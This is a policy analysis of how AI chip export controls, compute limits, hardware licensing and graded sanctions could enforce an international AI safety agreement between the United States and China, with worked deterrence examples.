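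In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their customers. A laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). These conditions protect American supply and restrict who can use the chips. They do not require Chinese developers to test their models or limit their training runs, so China cannot secure its supply of chips by developing AI more safely.

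Another US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, and existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The US government had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

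Under the November rule, a supplier has to presume a forbidden use if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI agreement could treat a refusal to answer questions in a similar way. An honest operator could then clear itself easily by answering, unless it had promised its customers secrecy.

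The United States has hesitated to use the rules it already has. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A state that wants good relations with its rival may be slow to impose even a sanction that only restricts chips.

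Frequent rule changes weaken the deterrent further, because State B has less reason to comply if it expects to lose its chips either way. If the supplier had a 30% chance per period of cutting B off for reasons unrelated to compliance, the smallest sanction that would deter cheating would rise from about 22 units to about 32. A treaty that guaranteed supply to compliant states could therefore deter more cheating than a harsher export rule.

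### China's objections to chips with remote controls

China has already objected to the idea of chips that foreigners could track or disable. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. US Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, so the concern is unlikely to fade.

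Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build trust in the hardware. Rival blocs could design it together and justify each choice, or each chip could have two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Inspectors could also test random samples. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

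These measures could rule out hidden controls, but expiring licences are an open control. China would have to accept that other states could stop its data centres under agreed conditions, and the United States would have to give China similar power over American ones. China's complaint was about controls that the United States might impose alone, so we cannot infer that it would reject a reciprocal system. Reciprocity might appeal to whichever state was behind, because it could use its veto to slow the leader down, but the leader would dislike it for the same reason.

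### Which way the link should run

Withdrawing safety cooperation to punish a breach of a compute limit makes little sense. If members stopped sharing test results or warnings about dangerous behaviour, all of them would be less safe. Cutting compute to punish a safety breach is more promising, because monitors can check that the accused member has turned off the right number of chips, and members can adjust or lift the cut.

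Linking two policies can weaken the one that was easier to enforce, as Limão found. Unreliable safety findings could disrupt a compute limit that was working well, which is the kind of contagion Thomas and Willig describe. If members respond to a safety finding by reducing the accused state's compute allowance, the compute limit stays in force. If they instead suspend their own limits, a disputed test result could restart the race. A safety finding alone should therefore never release other members from their compute limits.

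Members can also choose safety commitments that produce clearer evidence. For example, Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers could be required to use a set amount of compute to supervise each model they deploy, and that chips could verify this. Such a rule would not show whether the supervision was any good, but it would reveal the most obvious shortcut, which is using too little compute for it.

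This hypothetical example shows how a graded response could protect the compute limit. State B has promised to run certain safety tests and would gain 5 units in half a year by skipping them. Reviewers examine its records every three months. They reach an ambiguous finding 20% of the time if B complies and 60% if it does not. Inspectors follow up each ambiguous finding with a visit. They confirm a breach in 50% of visits if B is not complying and, by mistake, in 1% of visits if it is.

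| Finding | Response | Loss to B | Chance in half a year if B complies | Chance if B skips the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | Inspection | 0.2 | 36% | 84% |
| Ambiguous twice in a row | Delay to new chips | 2 | 4% | 18% |
| Confirmed breach | Suspension of some existing capacity | 10 | 0.4% | 51% |

B loses an average of 0.2 units if it complies and about 5.7 if it skips the tests, so the extra loss from skipping them exceeds the gain of 5. If members instead suspended existing capacity after any ambiguous finding, they would need a suspension of about the same size, 10.4 units, to deter B. But an honest state would then have capacity suspended in 36% of half-years and lose an average of 3.75 units.

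Most of the deterrence comes from the inspections. If inspectors could confirm only 10% of real breaches, B would lose less than 2 units more by skipping the tests than by complying, which is too little to deter it from skipping them. A graded response therefore suits only promises that leave clear records.

The example also assumes that errors are independent. If the same faulty test caused both ambiguous findings, an honest state would face a delay in about 20% of half-years instead of 4%. The American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had this problem. A different team should therefore do the second review, with different tests where possible.

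### Limits of compute as a sanction

States with large chip stockpiles can withstand a cut in supply for some time, and a state planning a breach would probably buy extra chips first. The MIRI team points out that stockpiles lose value as chips wear out and become obsolete, but this takes years, so cutting supply is too slow to stop a breakout. Expiring licences would work faster, but only on chips that had the licensing controls from the start.

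Domestic chip production weakens the threat of a supply cutoff more permanently. The MIRI team thinks China is making slow progress on its own chips because the supply chain is complex. O'Keefe warns that a chip-based agreement without China would be seriously weaker if China succeeded in making them. Every threat to cut off chips also gives China another reason to make its own, so frequent use would make the sanction less effective. Members should probably save supply cuts for serious or repeated findings, and bring the new factories under the agreement before they make foreign chips unnecessary.

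States also depend unequally on others for chips, since nobody could withhold chips from the United States. An agreement based on supply alone would therefore punish American breaches weakly, and other states might see it as an extension of American export controls. The two leading states could each put part of their capacity under licences that the other had to renew, or accept equal cuts in their compute allowances. Equal cuts are simpler because they need no new hardware, though each state would have to impose the cuts on itself under inspection.

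Developers need compute for safety work, which includes testing models, studying how they work and supervising those already in use. If members suspended a fifth of a state's computing capacity, its developers might cut this work first to protect their commercial projects, which would make a safety breach worse. Members could exempt specified tests and the supervision of existing models, but not new training runs, even if a developer described them as safety research. Monitors would still have to check the exempt chips, because a developer could use them to improve its next model.
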